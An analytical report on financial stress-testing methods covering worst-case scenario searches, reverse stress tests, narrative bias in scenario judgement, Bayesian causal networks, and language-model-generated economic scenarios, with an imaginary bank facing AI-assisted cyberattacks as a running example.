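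Mokinski applied the method to German banks, using a model of seven economic variables over sixteen quarters. Banks borrow for short periods and lend for long ones, so they do worse when short-term interest rates rise relative to long-term rates. The severity function gave most weight to a high short-term rate and less to a low ten-year yield and low output. Mokinski compared the result with a recession imposed by hand, in which output two years ahead is 6% below the baseline, and with a combination of the two.

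| Scenario, figures for 2018 | Short-term rate | Ten-year yield | Output compared with baseline | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed recession, no search | −1.9% | −0.1% | −5.0% | 7.0% |
| Search alone | 0.9% | 0.2% | +0.8% | 5.2% |
| Search with imposed recession | −0.9% | −0.2% | −4.9% | 6.5% |

The search alone produced a mild boom. Short-term rates usually rise when the economy is strong, so a boom was the most plausible way to reach a high score, but the score was the wrong target. Mokinski shows the same effect with two variables that both add to severity but tend to move in opposite directions. If one has a much larger weight, the method produces a scenario in which the other improves, because that makes the scenario more plausible and only slightly less severe.

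The recession scenario chosen without a search was not very harmful to banks either, because short-term rates fell so far that their interest margins widened. Mokinski judged the combined scenario the best of the three, based on knowledge of how banks earn money. Without that knowledge, the boom would have gone into the stress test labelled as 99% severe.

### Going beyond the observed range

Both methods describe the extremes using averages, spreads and correlations that come mainly from ordinary years. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, 2026) works directly on the extremes, using the branch of probability that studies how fast the chances of rare events shrink as the events become more extreme. One of the main results of large deviations theory is that when a very rare event happens, it almost always happens in the least unlikely way.

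Deo first rescales every factor so that equally rare values get equal scores. Each combination of extreme moves then has a cost, and the higher the cost, the faster the probability of that combination vanishes. For a large loss threshold u,

P(loss > u) ≈ exp(−κ · t(u)),

where t(u) grows with the threshold and κ is the lowest cost of any combination that produces such a loss. The lowest-cost combinations are the plausible ones, and scenarios far from them account for a negligible share of the large losses. In the two-factor example with normal factors, the least unlikely way to lose £19.3 billion is the scenario that the search found, a 4.8-point fall in output and a 48% fall in shares. (*Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) applies the same idea to reverse stress tests.)

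Deo stretches the observations to get scenarios worse than any in the records. The method multiplies the largest factor in each observation by a number s, and the smaller ones by less, according to their size. With s = 2, for example, values of 10 and 3 become 20 and about 4.5. Deo keeps the stretched observations whose losses exceed the threshold, and chooses the smallest s that leaves about 50 of them. Deo proves that, under the theory's assumptions, stretching makes large losses more common without changing the combinations of factors most likely to cause them.

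Deo tested this on two simulated financial networks. In one, 30 reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers) shared the losses on 10 risky objects. In the other, 30 banks owed one another money, 20 outside factors determined their losses, and a bank that could not pay in full passed the shortfall on. Deo gave the method between 250 and 1,000 observations and compared its scenarios with the true answer from a million simulated draws. Each experiment was repeated 1,000 times.

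Deo compared the method with two alternatives. One reused whatever large losses the sample contained. The other was a Gaussian copula, a standard model that links factors through normal-curve correlations, and Deo gave it the correct distribution for each individual factor. For one-in-a-hundred losses in the bank network, Deo's method was more accurate than either alternative, whether the banks were all connected, linked through one hub, or arranged as a core and a periphery. For one-in-a-thousand losses among the reinsurers, the Gaussian copula produced no examples in 100,000 attempts, while Deo's method still recovered the size of the losses, the share of firms in distress and how concentrated the losses were.

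The results are strong for such small samples, but Deo generated the data from a model that fits the theory. The theory assumes that extreme values of each factor become rare quickly, which excludes the fattest tails, and that losses grow roughly in proportion to the shocks once the shocks are large. The experiments show that the method works when these conditions hold. They don't test whether real markets meet the conditions, and a sample with no extreme events is poor evidence either way.

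### The premises, tested against missing precedents

All these methods assume that the analysts know the risk factors, can estimate how the factors behave jointly, and have the right loss or severity function.

For a record move, such as an unusually deep fall in house prices, the factors are familiar and the search is useful, but the estimates of distance are less reliable. Breuer and colleagues estimated their distribution from data for 1989–2005, a calm period in which Austrian output had a yearly standard deviation of about 1%. On a normal curve, a fall 5.42 standard deviations below the average would happen less than once in 30 million years. Yet Austrian output fell by more than 3% in 2009, the year the paper appeared. This error doesn't undermine the finding that exchange rates threaten franc loans, but the figure of 5.42 does not mean much. Gavell and colleagues measured the Federal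 Reserve's scenarios in the same way, and adding the pandemic to the data made the scenarios look more plausible. A loss function can also fail outside its usual range. In the case of the franc loans, a small fall in the euro helped the bank but a large one ruined it.

The worst-case estimate depends more on the correlations when a scenario combines factors in a new way. In the two-factor example, raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.9 increases the worst loss by about a fifth and makes a loss above £19.3 billion nearly five times as likely. Analysts who do not know the correlation can still put an upper limit on the worst loss, which would be £24 billion under perfect correlation. Such a limit is much less useful with many factors. If 100 AI systems each add the same amount of risk, the worst loss is ten times as large when they fail in perfect step as when they fail independently. That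 range shows that the correlation matters, but it is too wide for a planner to decide how much capital or spare capacity to hold.

*Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (2026) offers a partial remedy for correlations that change in a crisis. It re-estimates the covariances using only the 5% of past days closest to the stress scenario. This should help if the records include some days that resemble the scenario, but otherwise the closest 5% may be ordinary days.

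Analysts cannot calculate the distance of a scenario with a new mechanism, such as the AI model that abruptly learns to break into banks' software. They lack data on the damage, and they also lack the average, spread and covariances that the distance formula needs. The scenario's distance is therefore undefined rather than large. The danger is that analysts leave the factor out, run the search on the rest and report a worst case that looks complete. Breuer and colleagues first say that their method misses no plausible, harmful scenario "in a model of portfolio risk", but in their conclusion they drop the qualification and say that no harmful scenarios are missed.

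### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the search can answer that some of these premises are less strict than they seem. Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Systematic stress tests with entropic plausibility constraints*, search over whole probability distributions instead of single scenarios. They look for the most damaging distribution within a set relative entropy of the original estimate, where relative entropy measures how far one distribution departs from another. The search therefore allows for limited error in the original estimate. This is a good answer for record moves and new combinations, but not for new mechanisms, because relative entropy is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to events that have zero probability in the original.

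Their best reply for new mechanisms is that experts can supply the missing numbers as subjective probabilities, meaning degrees of belief. Anyone who writes a scenario by hand already makes such guesses without stating them. Writing the guesses down lets colleagues dispute each one, and the search can still find combinations the experts overlooked.

Suppose the two-factor bank adds a third factor, days without payments after an AI-assisted attack, at a cost of £2 billion a day. Suppose also that experts agree the attacks are unrelated to output and share prices but disagree about how widely the length of an outage varies. If the standard deviation is two days, the worst case at k = 3 includes an outage of about three days and a loss of £22.8 billion. If it is six days, the outage lasts about 16 days and the loss is £40.9 billion.

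The defenders are right that this is better than a single invented outage, because everyone can see which number causes the difference. But the search does little to help set that number, and it can't help at all until someone has thought of the outage. For a new mechanism, most of the work is therefore finding the right factor and judging its range, before any optimisation.

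## Reverse stress tests, which start from the failure

Reverse stress testing is one way to look for risk factors nobody has thought of. Testers first name a failure, such as a bank that cannot make payments, then work backwards to events that could cause it. They can begin without a cloud outage or a hacking AI model in mind, because asking what would stop payments leads them to ask which systems payments depend on.

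*Stress testing* (Brough, 2008) describes a 2005 discussion paper in which the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then supervised UK banks and insurers, listed the reverse stress test as a way to explore a firm's "point of failure". But according to the Basel Committee, most managers before the financial crisis saw little value in analysing an event that had only a remote chance of happening.

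By August 2008 an industry group on counterparty risk, CRMPG III, had suggested a reverse stress test in its report *Containing Systemic Risk*. The test would concentrate on contagion, the spread of trouble from one firm or market to another. The FSA soon proposed to make reverse tests compulsory. *FSA plans reverse stress tests* reports that the regulator complained that firms' scenarios were often very short and ignored the links between their risks. The FSA also feared another crisis like that of Northern Rock, the mortgage lender that suffered a run in 2007. The Basel Committee included reverse tests in its principles of May 2009. The FSA published final rules that December, and banks and insurers had to comply a year later.

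The Basel Committee thought reverse stress tests especially useful for new products and markets that had never been under severe strain, and for businesses that looked exceptionally profitable for their risk. In both cases, a model may show small losses only because its data contain no bad years.

### What counts as failure

Under the UK PRA Rulebook's *Reverse stress testing*, a business plan failed when the market lost confidence in the firm and the firm could no longer carry on its business. This could happen well before the firm used up its financial resources, for example if most of its trading partners refused to deal with it.

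The FSA's *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011), a collection of answers to firms' questions, left the exact definition to each firm. Managers could start from a cause (investors notice that the firm has lent too much to a risky sector), a consequence (other firms stop trading with it) or an impact (it loses its revenue). Excessive caution could also qualify, if a firm took so little risk that it lost its income to competitors.

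A scenario counted only if the firm still failed after taking every rescue measure available at the time. Managers were supposed to ask what would have saved the firm, and to strengthen its existing measures or prepare new ones. This is probably the most practical part of the method, because it turns a failure scenario into a list of things to fix.

People have disagreed about the name from the start. The UK Actuarial Profession's *Response to CP08/24*, a reply to the FSA's proposal, called it "somewhat misleading". Some researchers also use the name for a different method. *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* aims to work backwards from a loss, but its procedure starts with a chosen fall in one type of asset and estimates the likely movements of the others, without including a failure in the calculation.

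### The least implausible way to fail

*Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* turns the search into an optimisation problem. A scenario s has two parts. One is g, the rise in geopolitical tension above today's level, and the other is x, a list of economic and financial changes. R(s) is the bank's CET1 ratio after the scenario, R* is the ratio that counts as failure, and f(s) is the probability density, which measures how likely scenarios close to s are. The analyst solves:

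maximise f(s), subject to R(s) ≤ R* and g > 0

The solution is the most likely scenario in which tension rises and the ratio falls to the threshold. If the factors are normally distributed, this is the scenario with the smallest Mahalanobis distance. The worst-case search in the previous section did the reverse and found the largest loss for a fixed distance.

To calculate R(s), the model begins with the borrowers. If p₀ is a borrower's probability of default today and p is the probability under stress, then

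log[p / (1 − p)] = log[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] + βx + δg,

where β and δ measure how sensitive the borrower's industry is to the economy and to geopolitical tension. If the last two terms add up to 1, for example, a 2% probability of default becomes 5.3%. The model also lowers the amount the bank recovers from each default. It then estimates the loss on all the loans, subtracts it from capital and recalculates the risk-weighted assets.

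The model subtracts an unusually bad loss for the scenario. If the analyst sets that loss at the 99% confidence level, a bank in a scenario exactly at the threshold would breach the threshold only one time in a hundred. The "most probable" failure could therefore be a scenario that the bank would normally survive, and a board should know this before it reads the result.

### A ladder of stress levels

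A single answer can look more precise than it is, so the paper adds a series of geopolitical stress levels, from mild to severe. At each level, the analyst finds the most plausible economic conditions that would make the bank fail.

The imaginary bank from the first section has £15 billion of capital and £100 billion of risk-weighted assets. If those assets stay the same, it must lose £3 billion for its capital ratio to fall by three percentage points. Suppose it loses £0.5 billion for each standard deviation that tension rises, and another £0.5 billion for each percentage point that output falls. Output has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the correlation between rising tension and falling output is 0.3.

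| Rise in tension (standard deviations) | Fall in output needed | Distance | Likelihood compared with the best scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 points | 2.5 | 77% |
| 1.5 (close to the best) | 4.5 points | 2.4 | about 100% |
| 2 | 4 points | 2.5 | 84% |
| 3 | 3 points | 3.1 | 17% |
| 4 | 2 points | 4.0 | 0.6% |

The first three rows are almost equally plausible, so it would be a mistake to prepare only for the second. At the highest level of tension, a mild recession is enough to make the bank fail, but that combination is very unlikely under these assumptions.

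The method keeps every failing scenario whose likelihood is close enough to that of the most likely one. If the analyst accepts any scenario at least half as likely, only the first three rows remain. This matters more when a bank can fail in different ways. A lender might suffer bad loans when interest rates rise and thin margins when they fall, and an analyst who kept only the likelier scenario would miss the other.

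A committee cannot discuss an infinite set of scenarios, so the analyst generates many candidates and selects a few, typically 5 to 12. The first is the most plausible scenario, and each later one is the candidate farthest from all those already chosen. The analyst reports each selected scenario with its resulting capital ratio, distance and main causes.

The framework has not yet been fully tested on real loans, and its definition of the threshold contains an error. The paper cuts the starting ratio by 3% of itself and calls this a counterpart to the ECB's target, which is a fall of 300 basis points, or three percentage points. From a starting ratio of 15%, the ECB's target gives 12%, while the paper's formula gives 14.55%. Under that formula, the bank in the example above would "fail" after losing £0.45 billion, in a scenario where output falls by only 0.7 points.

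### What 110 banks came up with

The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) reports on the largest reverse stress test discussed here, in which each of 110 banks had to design a geopolitical scenario that would reduce its CET1 ratio by at least 300 basis points. The ECB used the exercise to examine how well banks run stress tests and will not adjust its capital guidance because of the results.

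The ECB based the target on past crises. When an EU banking sector lost capital in a given year over the previous 15 to 20 years, the median fall was about 225 to 250 basis points. The ECB therefore described 300 basis points as conservative but not excessively severe. About 20% of the banks chose a higher target. The banks could assume that central banks would change interest rates, but not that governments would provide support beyond what they had already approved.

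A fall of this size would mean a very bad year, but most banks would survive it. The imaginary bank would still have a ratio of 12%, far above its 7% hurdle. The target made the exercise manageable and gave every bank the same minimum. However, the events that lower a bank's capital ratio by three percentage points may differ from those that make it fail, just as the worst case for the Austrian bank's safer franc loans changed when the researchers widened their search.

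The banks' scenarios varied widely. Common triggers included military conflict, broken supply chains, sanctions, political instability and cyberattacks. Many banks described an escalation of the war in Ukraine, a trade dispute between China and the United States, or tension in the Taiwan Strait. About a quarter named a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. The consultancy KPMG (2026) notes that banks had mostly settled their scenarios well before fighting broke out in the Gulf in late February 2026, and calls their focus on energy prices prescient. This is weak evidence of foresight, because most banks did not name the region and the ECB had asked each one for the scenario that mattered most to it, which was not necessarily the most likely one.

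Some scenarios were ordinary recessions, while others combined a shrinking economy with high inflation. Interest rates rose in some and fell in others. Most of the capital loss came from bad loans or lower interest income. The ECB compared the shocks with each variable's history and found that their size also varied widely.

The ECB judged most of the scenarios economically meaningful but found some odd results. Some banks expected to expand their lending more than seemed realistic in a crisis. In other banks' models, loan losses moved in an unexpected direction, in some cases falling.

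Liquidity was another weak point in the banks' scenarios. The liquidity coverage ratio compares a bank's cash and easily sold assets with the money that could flow out during a month of stress, and the minimum is 100%. The median ratio in the scenarios fell from 186% to 163% over a year. Several banks projected no meaningful strain on liquidity despite losing so much capital. This is hard to believe, because depositors and lenders often withdraw money when they hear that a bank has made large losses. A bank that models capital and cash separately can overlook the loss of confidence that the UK rules treated as the point of failure.

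The banks also had to list operational problems that their scenarios might cause. Cyberattacks appeared on 86 lists and came first on 57, and 44 banks named disruption at an outside supplier. But these risks did not count towards the 300 basis points. Several of the other 24 banks did assume cyberattacks on outside infrastructure, and included the damage mainly as bad loans. The EU's 2025 scenario had a similar gap, which the reverse test did not close because the banks still measured failure in capital.

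### The same rescue plan, many times over

Each bank also explained how it would respond. The most common plan, which 74% of the banks listed, was to strengthen computer systems and prepare to recover from cyberattacks. Several financial measures were almost as common.

| Planned measure | Share of banks |
|---|---|
| Suspend dividends or cut other payouts | 59% |
| Reduce or stop new business | 50% |
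| Tighten lending standards | 47% |
| Sell portfolios or other assets | 40% |
| Raise new capital | 22% |

The ECB considered most of these measures reasonable for a single bank but warned that they may work less well when many banks take them at once. If 40% of the banks try to sell loans in the same month, the usual buyers will be among the sellers and prices will fall. If half of them reduce or stop new business, firms that need credit may fail, which would deepen the recession. Discovering these effects requires a system-wide exercise in which institutions respond to one another, because a bank's own reverse test does not include the other banks' plans.

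### Strong bank or insensitive model

Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to reach the target. A bank that loses three points of capital only in an economic collapse may have safe loans, but the ECB points out that its model may also not respond enough to the scenario.

The imaginary bank shows why the result alone cannot settle this. If both of its sensitivities were halved, it would lose £0.25 billion for each step in tension and for each point of output. The least implausible failure would then require output to fall by 8.9 points instead of 4.5, and the distance would double to 4.8. The bank would report exactly these figures whether its loans were really half as risky or its loans were unchanged and its model missed half the damage.

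Supervisors need outside evidence to tell the two apart. They can run the model on a past recession and see whether it reproduces the losses, or compare banks with similar borrowers. If two lenders hold similar mortgages and one says house prices would have to fall twice as far for it to lose the same amount, supervisors have reason to examine its model more closely.

These checks are much harder for a new kind of event. KPMG reports that the 2026 Gulf conflict interrupted supplies of helium, urea and synthetic polymers, and that few banks had enough data to work out which borrowers would suffer. If a bank's analysts left those supply chains out of their model, it would show almost no loss from a shortage, however long it lasted, and the bank would seem very resilient.

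### How far the method avoids probabilities

Sarma and colleagues left open the problem of how to choose among plausible scenarios without relying on the odds. Starting from the failure seems to offer a way around it. Testers choose an outcome and work out what could lead to it, so they don't need to decide in advance whether a war or a cyberattack is more likely.

The FSA accepted part of this argument. It told firms they could rank their scenarios by likelihood without assigning probabilities. Firms were to submit the most likely of the scenarios that would cause failure, even if all were remote. Ranking scenarios is easier than estimating their probabilities, and the formal method offers some support for it. If the analyst replaces the normal distribution with a Student t distribution, which gives extreme events more weight, and keeps the same covariances, the least implausible failure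 does not change.

But the failure scenario's probability can change enormously with the assumed distribution. For the bank with halved sensitivities, a shock at least as far from average as the failure scenario has a chance of about one in 110,000 under the normal distribution. Under a Student t distribution with six degrees of freedom, which the paper uses for illustration, the chance is about one in 315. An analyst could therefore be right about which failure to worry about most and still not know whether it is likely enough to justify spending money on it.

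Even with the right distribution, the paper's plausibility score is higher than the chance of the loss, because it counts equally remote shocks in every direction, including economic booms. For the original bank, the score is 5.5%, but under the normal distribution the chance of losing £3 billion or more is 0.8%.

The UK's PRA Rulebook also required firms to assess how likely their failure scenarios were, and to act when the risk of failure was unacceptably high. Ranking the scenarios is not enough to meet this requirement, because a ranking does not show whether the risk from the top scenario is unacceptably high.

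Testers running a reverse test don't have to choose a trigger at the start, but they do have to define failure, and the difference between 12% and 14.55% shows how much depends on the definition. They also need a model that connects events to the failure, even if it is only a diagram on a whiteboard. For the formal version, they also need a list of risk factors in advance, just as they do for the worst-case search.

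The less mathematical version is therefore more promising for a risk with a new mechanism. Suppose the imaginary bank's managers define failure as five days without payments. Working backwards, they might list a cloud outage, a faulty software update, sabotage by an employee and an AI-assisted attack. They cannot say how likely the last one is, but if all four would stop the same payment system, a separate backup would help against each of them. If the risk from the more familiar causes, which the managers can estimate, already justifies the cost of a backup, they don't need a probability for the AI attack. This reasoning fails if such an attack could disable both systems at once, and the managers need to understand how the attack would work to judge whether it could.

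## Narrative bias: why a detailed story seems more likely than it is

The imaginary bank's managers have a list of events that could stop payments for five days. Suppose one manager turns the AI-assisted attack into a story. Criminals steal a powerful model in March, use it to find a flaw in the payment system and strike on the last Friday of the month, when wages are due. Colleagues will probably find this more believable than the bare statement that an AI-assisted attack could stop payments. But the story is less probable, because the statement also covers attacks in other months, by other culprits and with other methods.

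Narrative bias is the tendency to judge a coherent, detailed story more likely than its probability warrants. Planners are also prone to two other biases, availability and anchoring. Availability is the tendency to judge events more likely when they come to mind easily, as recent ones do. It may explain why many euro area banks chose an escalation of the war in Ukraine for their reverse tests, and why US planners after 2001 devoted most of their national disaster scenarios to terrorism. A planner can counter it by looking for events that nobody has mentioned lately. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a starting figure, such as the depth of the last recession, and a planner can counter it by starting again from a different number. Neither remedy helps much when a story persuades people because its parts fit together.

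### Experiments on students, doctors and forecasters

A combination of two events can never be more probable than either event alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often judge otherwise. They described to 142 undergraduates a woman called Linda, who was 31, outspoken and bright, had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They then asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second answer, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

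Tversky and Kahneman tested whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. They asked a new group to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, and 82% still rated the combination higher. The error rate fell to 56% when people had to say which statement they would bet on. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, it fell to 36%. Expertise in the subject gave much less protection. When doctors ranked the symptoms a patient might have by likelihood, an average of 91% placed an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone.

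The experiment closest to stress testing took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability of an outcome in 1983, and another estimated the probability of the same outcome together with a possible cause. Students in Canada answered similar questions. The figures below are geometric means, a type of average that limits the effect of a few very high answers.

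| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Russia invades Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

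Tversky and Kahneman think people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. An invasion of Poland would have made a diplomatic break quite likely, and that high probability raised the estimate for the whole story. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. Asked about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% of students thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question combined one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, only 29% made the error.

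This is awkward for scenario designers, who work to supply causal links. Each step in the European designers' account of tariffs, failing supply chains and falling property prices explains the next, which makes the account useful but may also make readers find it too convincing.

The mention of Poland may also have improved some forecasters' estimates. Nobody at the congress saw both versions of a question, so some of those who read about Poland may have recognised a route to a diplomatic break that the others had overlooked. In that case, 0.14% was too low and 0.47% was closer to the truth. This explanation does not work for the Linda experiment, because the same people compared both statements. It remains possible for the Istanbul experiment, where the gap probably reflects both excessive belief in a story and a failure of imagination that the story corrected.

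Other research has also found both drawbacks and benefits in imagining scenarios. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning, and they then judged the result they had imagined more likely. But Paul Schoemaker, who studies management, reported in 1993 that people often gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working through several scenarios, which helps because most people's ranges are too narrow. Tversky and Kahneman themselves thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but objected to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

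### Long chains and many routes

Suppose a story about an AI failure has five steps, each 70% likely once the previous one has happened. The probability of the whole story is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17,

or about 17%. A reader who checks the steps one by one will find each of them more likely than not, and may well finish the story thinking the same of the ending. Small errors also accumulate. If the reader is slightly too generous and puts each step at 80%, the total rises to 33%, almost double. The same arithmetic applies to any long and specific forecast, including AI 2027, a detailed story about the next few years of AI development.

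However, the 17% is the probability of that particular story, and the harm at the end of it could come about in other ways. Suppose there are ten independent routes to the same harm, each with a probability of only 2%. The chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18,

or about 18%. A committee that reads ten scenarios at ten meetings could reasonably call each one far-fetched and still be wrong to conclude that the harm is unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman expected this mistake too. They argued that judging by scenarios favours an outcome that a series of likely steps would produce, such as the success of a plan, over an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. Most breakdowns of complex systems are of the second type.

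The ten routes have a combined probability of 18% only if they are independent. If all ten begin with the theft of the same AI model, their combined probability cannot exceed the probability of that theft. Planners therefore need to work out which routes share a cause before combining their probabilities.

### Rebonato's causal networks

In *A Bayesian Approach to Stress Testing and Scenario Analysis* (2010), the finance researcher Riccardo Rebonato proposed a method that handles both chains and shared causes. He wanted to solve a problem that Jeremy Berkowitz had identified in 1999. Berkowitz wrote that stress testing was in a "statistical purgatory" because it produced losses without showing whether anyone should worry about them. In *A Financially Justifiable and Practical Implementable Approach to Coherent Stress Testing*, Rebonato argues that a bank using a stress test to decide how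 much capital to hold needs to know the scenario's probability at least to an order of magnitude. Past data may not supply that probability. In the summer of 2012, for example, a break-up of the euro was very plausible, but no data set contained such an event.

The method uses a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of events joined by arrows from causes to effects. Rebonato and Denev (2011), in *Coherent Asset Allocation and Diversification in the Presence of Stress Events*, describe the steps. The manager picks a handful of events that either happen or don't, and draws the arrows. For an event with no cause in the diagram, the manager gives a rough probability, such as once in a business cycle or once in a century. For every other event, the manager says how likely it is given each combination of its direct causes. The probability of any complete outcome is then the product of these answers:

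P(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ) = P(e₁ | causes of e₁) × P(e₂ | causes of e₂) × … × P(eₙ | causes of eₙ)

Six events can combine in 64 ways, and nobody could estimate all those probabilities directly. Conditional probabilities are easier to estimate. *How to Escape the Statistical Purgatory of Stress Testing* (Rebonato, 2015) uses the example of a road accident. Few people could state their chance of being in hospital tomorrow, but most could guess that it would be roughly 40% to 60% if a car hit them.

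The same kind of judgement misled the forecasters in Istanbul, who seem to have treated the probability of an effect given its cause as the probability that both would happen. In Rebonato's method, people estimate the conditional probability explicitly and the network does the multiplication. This doesn't fully remove the bias because, as Rebonato and Denev acknowledge, people also tend to overestimate a conditional probability when they believe in the causal link.

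### A network with three events

The imaginary bank could draw a short chain. In the coming year, a powerful hacking model may leak to criminals. Attackers may disable the supplier that runs the bank's payment system. The bank may then be unable to make payments for five days. Suppose its experts agree on these figures:

- The chance of a leak is 10%.
- The chance that attackers disable the supplier is 20% after a leak and 2% otherwise.
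- The chance of a five-day failure is 50% if attackers disable the supplier and 1% otherwise, for example because of a faulty update.

The full story, with a leak, an attack and a failure, has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1%. But it is only one of four ways a five-day failure could happen.

| Model leaks | Attackers disable supplier | Probability of a failure by this route |
|---|---|---|
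| Yes | Yes | 1.00% |
| No | Yes | 0.90% |
| No | No | 0.88% |
| Yes | No | 0.08% |
| | **Any route** | **2.86%** |

The dramatic story accounts for about a third of the risk, so a bank that considered only that story would underestimate the chance of failure, even if it estimated the story's probability correctly.

The managers can now change the inputs to see which ones matter. If they double the chance that a leak leads to a successful attack, from 20% to 40%, the probability of failure rises from 2.9% to 3.8%. Doubling the 1% chance of a failure without any attack, a figure few people would debate, has the same effect. The most important input is the 50% chance that the bank cannot pay when its supplier is down. Doubling it raises the probability of failure to 4.8%. Rebonato finds that in realistic networks, too, only a few inputs have much effect on the answer, and recommends that senior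 managers concentrate on those.

The coherence check looks for answers that cannot all be true. Suppose the managers also ask the experts how likely it is that a model had leaked, given that payments failed for five days. An expert with the dramatic story in mind might say 80%. The earlier answers imply 38%, because routes with a leak make up 1.08 points of the 2.86. To keep the 80%, the expert would have to raise the chance of a leak from 10% to about 42%, or change some of the other answers a great deal. Otherwise, the expert has to revise the 80%.

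Such contradictions are hard to spot by eye in a large set of answers. Kwiatkowski and Rebonato (2011), in *A Coherent Aggregation Framework for Stress Testing and Scenario Analysis*, use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to make sure that a manager's conditional probabilities are consistent. They argue that this greatly limits how arbitrary subjective figures can be. If the answers conflict, similar methods can find the closest consistent set.

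But the check works only if experts answer more questions than the network needs. Each of the five figures in the list above could have been any number from 0% to 100% without contradicting the others, so a bank that collects only the necessary answers will always pass. It should ask some extra questions, preferably ones that go from effect to cause, as the question about the leak did.

In *Bringing together stress testing and capital models*, Bank of England staff members Georgescu and Sales (2015) applied a network to a more conventional problem, in which a rise in companies' borrowing costs leads to a share-price crash and both push down commercial property prices. Each shock had a 10% chance in any year, so if they were independent, all three would coincide in one year out of 1,000. Using the correlations in European insurance rules, Georgescu and Sales put the chance at 2.7%, or about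 one year in 37. The network also gave a 50% chance of a property crash after a share-price crash. They suggest that managers might challenge that figure by pointing out that two of the last three share-price crashes had involved large falls in property prices. A manager could hardly object so precisely to a five-page story. AI failures, however, have no official correlations to start from and few past cases with which to challenge the experts.

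### Are the numbers just invented?

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who was governor of the Bank of England during the 2008 crisis, would object to the whole exercise. Their 2020 book *Radical Uncertainty* argues that for many one-off events we cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. On this view, the 10% chance of a leak is a guess that looks like a measurement. Instead, Kay and King want decision-makers to ask what is going on, build the best narrative they can and invite others to challenge it.

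Rebonato and Denev reply that some risks lie between those that data can measure and those about which nobody can say anything. For these risks, rough probabilities are imperfect but useful. Rebonato adds that planners who insisted on data would have nothing to say about new situations, such as Greece leaving the euro next Monday.

Another reply is that decisions imply probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down. Suppose a five-day failure would cost the imaginary bank £500 million, and a backup would halve the chance of failure when attackers disable the supplier. If the chance of a leak is 1%, the backup saves an average of £2.7 million a year. If the chance is 50%, it saves £13.8 million. At a cost of £2 million a year, the backup is worth buying in either case, so the experts don't need to agree on the chance of a leak. At a cost of £5 million, it pays for itself only if that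 chance is above about 11%. The managers still can't measure the chance, but they now only need to judge whether it is above or below that level, and they must decide whether to buy the backup even if they decline to make that judgment.

This seems a good answer to the charge that invented numbers are useless, but it is weaker against the claim that nobody can list the outcomes. Like the worst-case search, a network cannot include an event that nobody has thought of, and the coherence check will not reveal the gap. A group that follows Kay and King's advice and relies on its best narrative is exposed to the bias that Tversky and Kahneman measured. The two approaches work better together, because the narrative suggests events and causal links, and the network shows how much of the risk lies outside the narrative.

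Sarma and colleagues want officials to prepare without first settling the odds, but they still want conditional forecasts, such as how the outlook for advanced AI would change under a different investment or diplomatic strategy. They observe that officials who know an event has a 20% chance of happening still know little about whether a particular action would change that chance.

### Scenarios written by language models

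Language models can produce stories far faster than a committee can, which might help with the problem of missing events. Soleimani (2025) tested the models on ordinary economic scenarios in *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline*. Soleimani posted the paper in December 2025 and later revised it with results from August 2026.

Soleimani wrote 30 prompt templates by hand, each describing a type of crisis. The model received a template and the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for one of the G7 countries. Some prompts also included profiles of similar economies, recent headlines or both. The model had to return figures for growth, inflation and the central bank's interest rate in late 2027, along with an explanation and a list of vulnerable industries. A filter rejected extreme or contradictory figures, and a separate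 program turned the rest into losses on two investment portfolios. Each run covered 840 combinations of country, template and background information. Soleimani ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna twice and Meta's much older Llama-3.1-8B once, and 2,420 scenarios passed the filter.

The severity came almost entirely from the prompts. Each template gave a range for the fall in growth, and GPT's average for each of the three severity levels was within 0.2 percentage points of the middle of the range, despite an instruction not to default to the middle. This looks like anchoring, which is also Soleimani's term for it. When Soleimani removed the ranges, the average shortfall in growth shrank from 3.85 percentage points to 2.20, and the scenarios became much more alike. GPT still labelled 95% of these milder recessions "severe".

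The stories and the numbers were only loosely related. Soleimani had another language model rate how serious each explanation sounded. Among GPT's severe and systemic scenarios, which made up almost three quarters of its total, the rating had no detectable relationship with the size of the fall in growth. Nobody has checked the ratings against human judgement, so they may be part of the problem. If the finding holds, a risk committee that reads and approves the story learns little about the figures the bank will use.

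Llama's scenarios varied much more at each severity level, but in about 90% of them the stated change did not match the reported level. Soleimani found this with an automatic comparison and doubts that an analyst reading the text would have noticed it.

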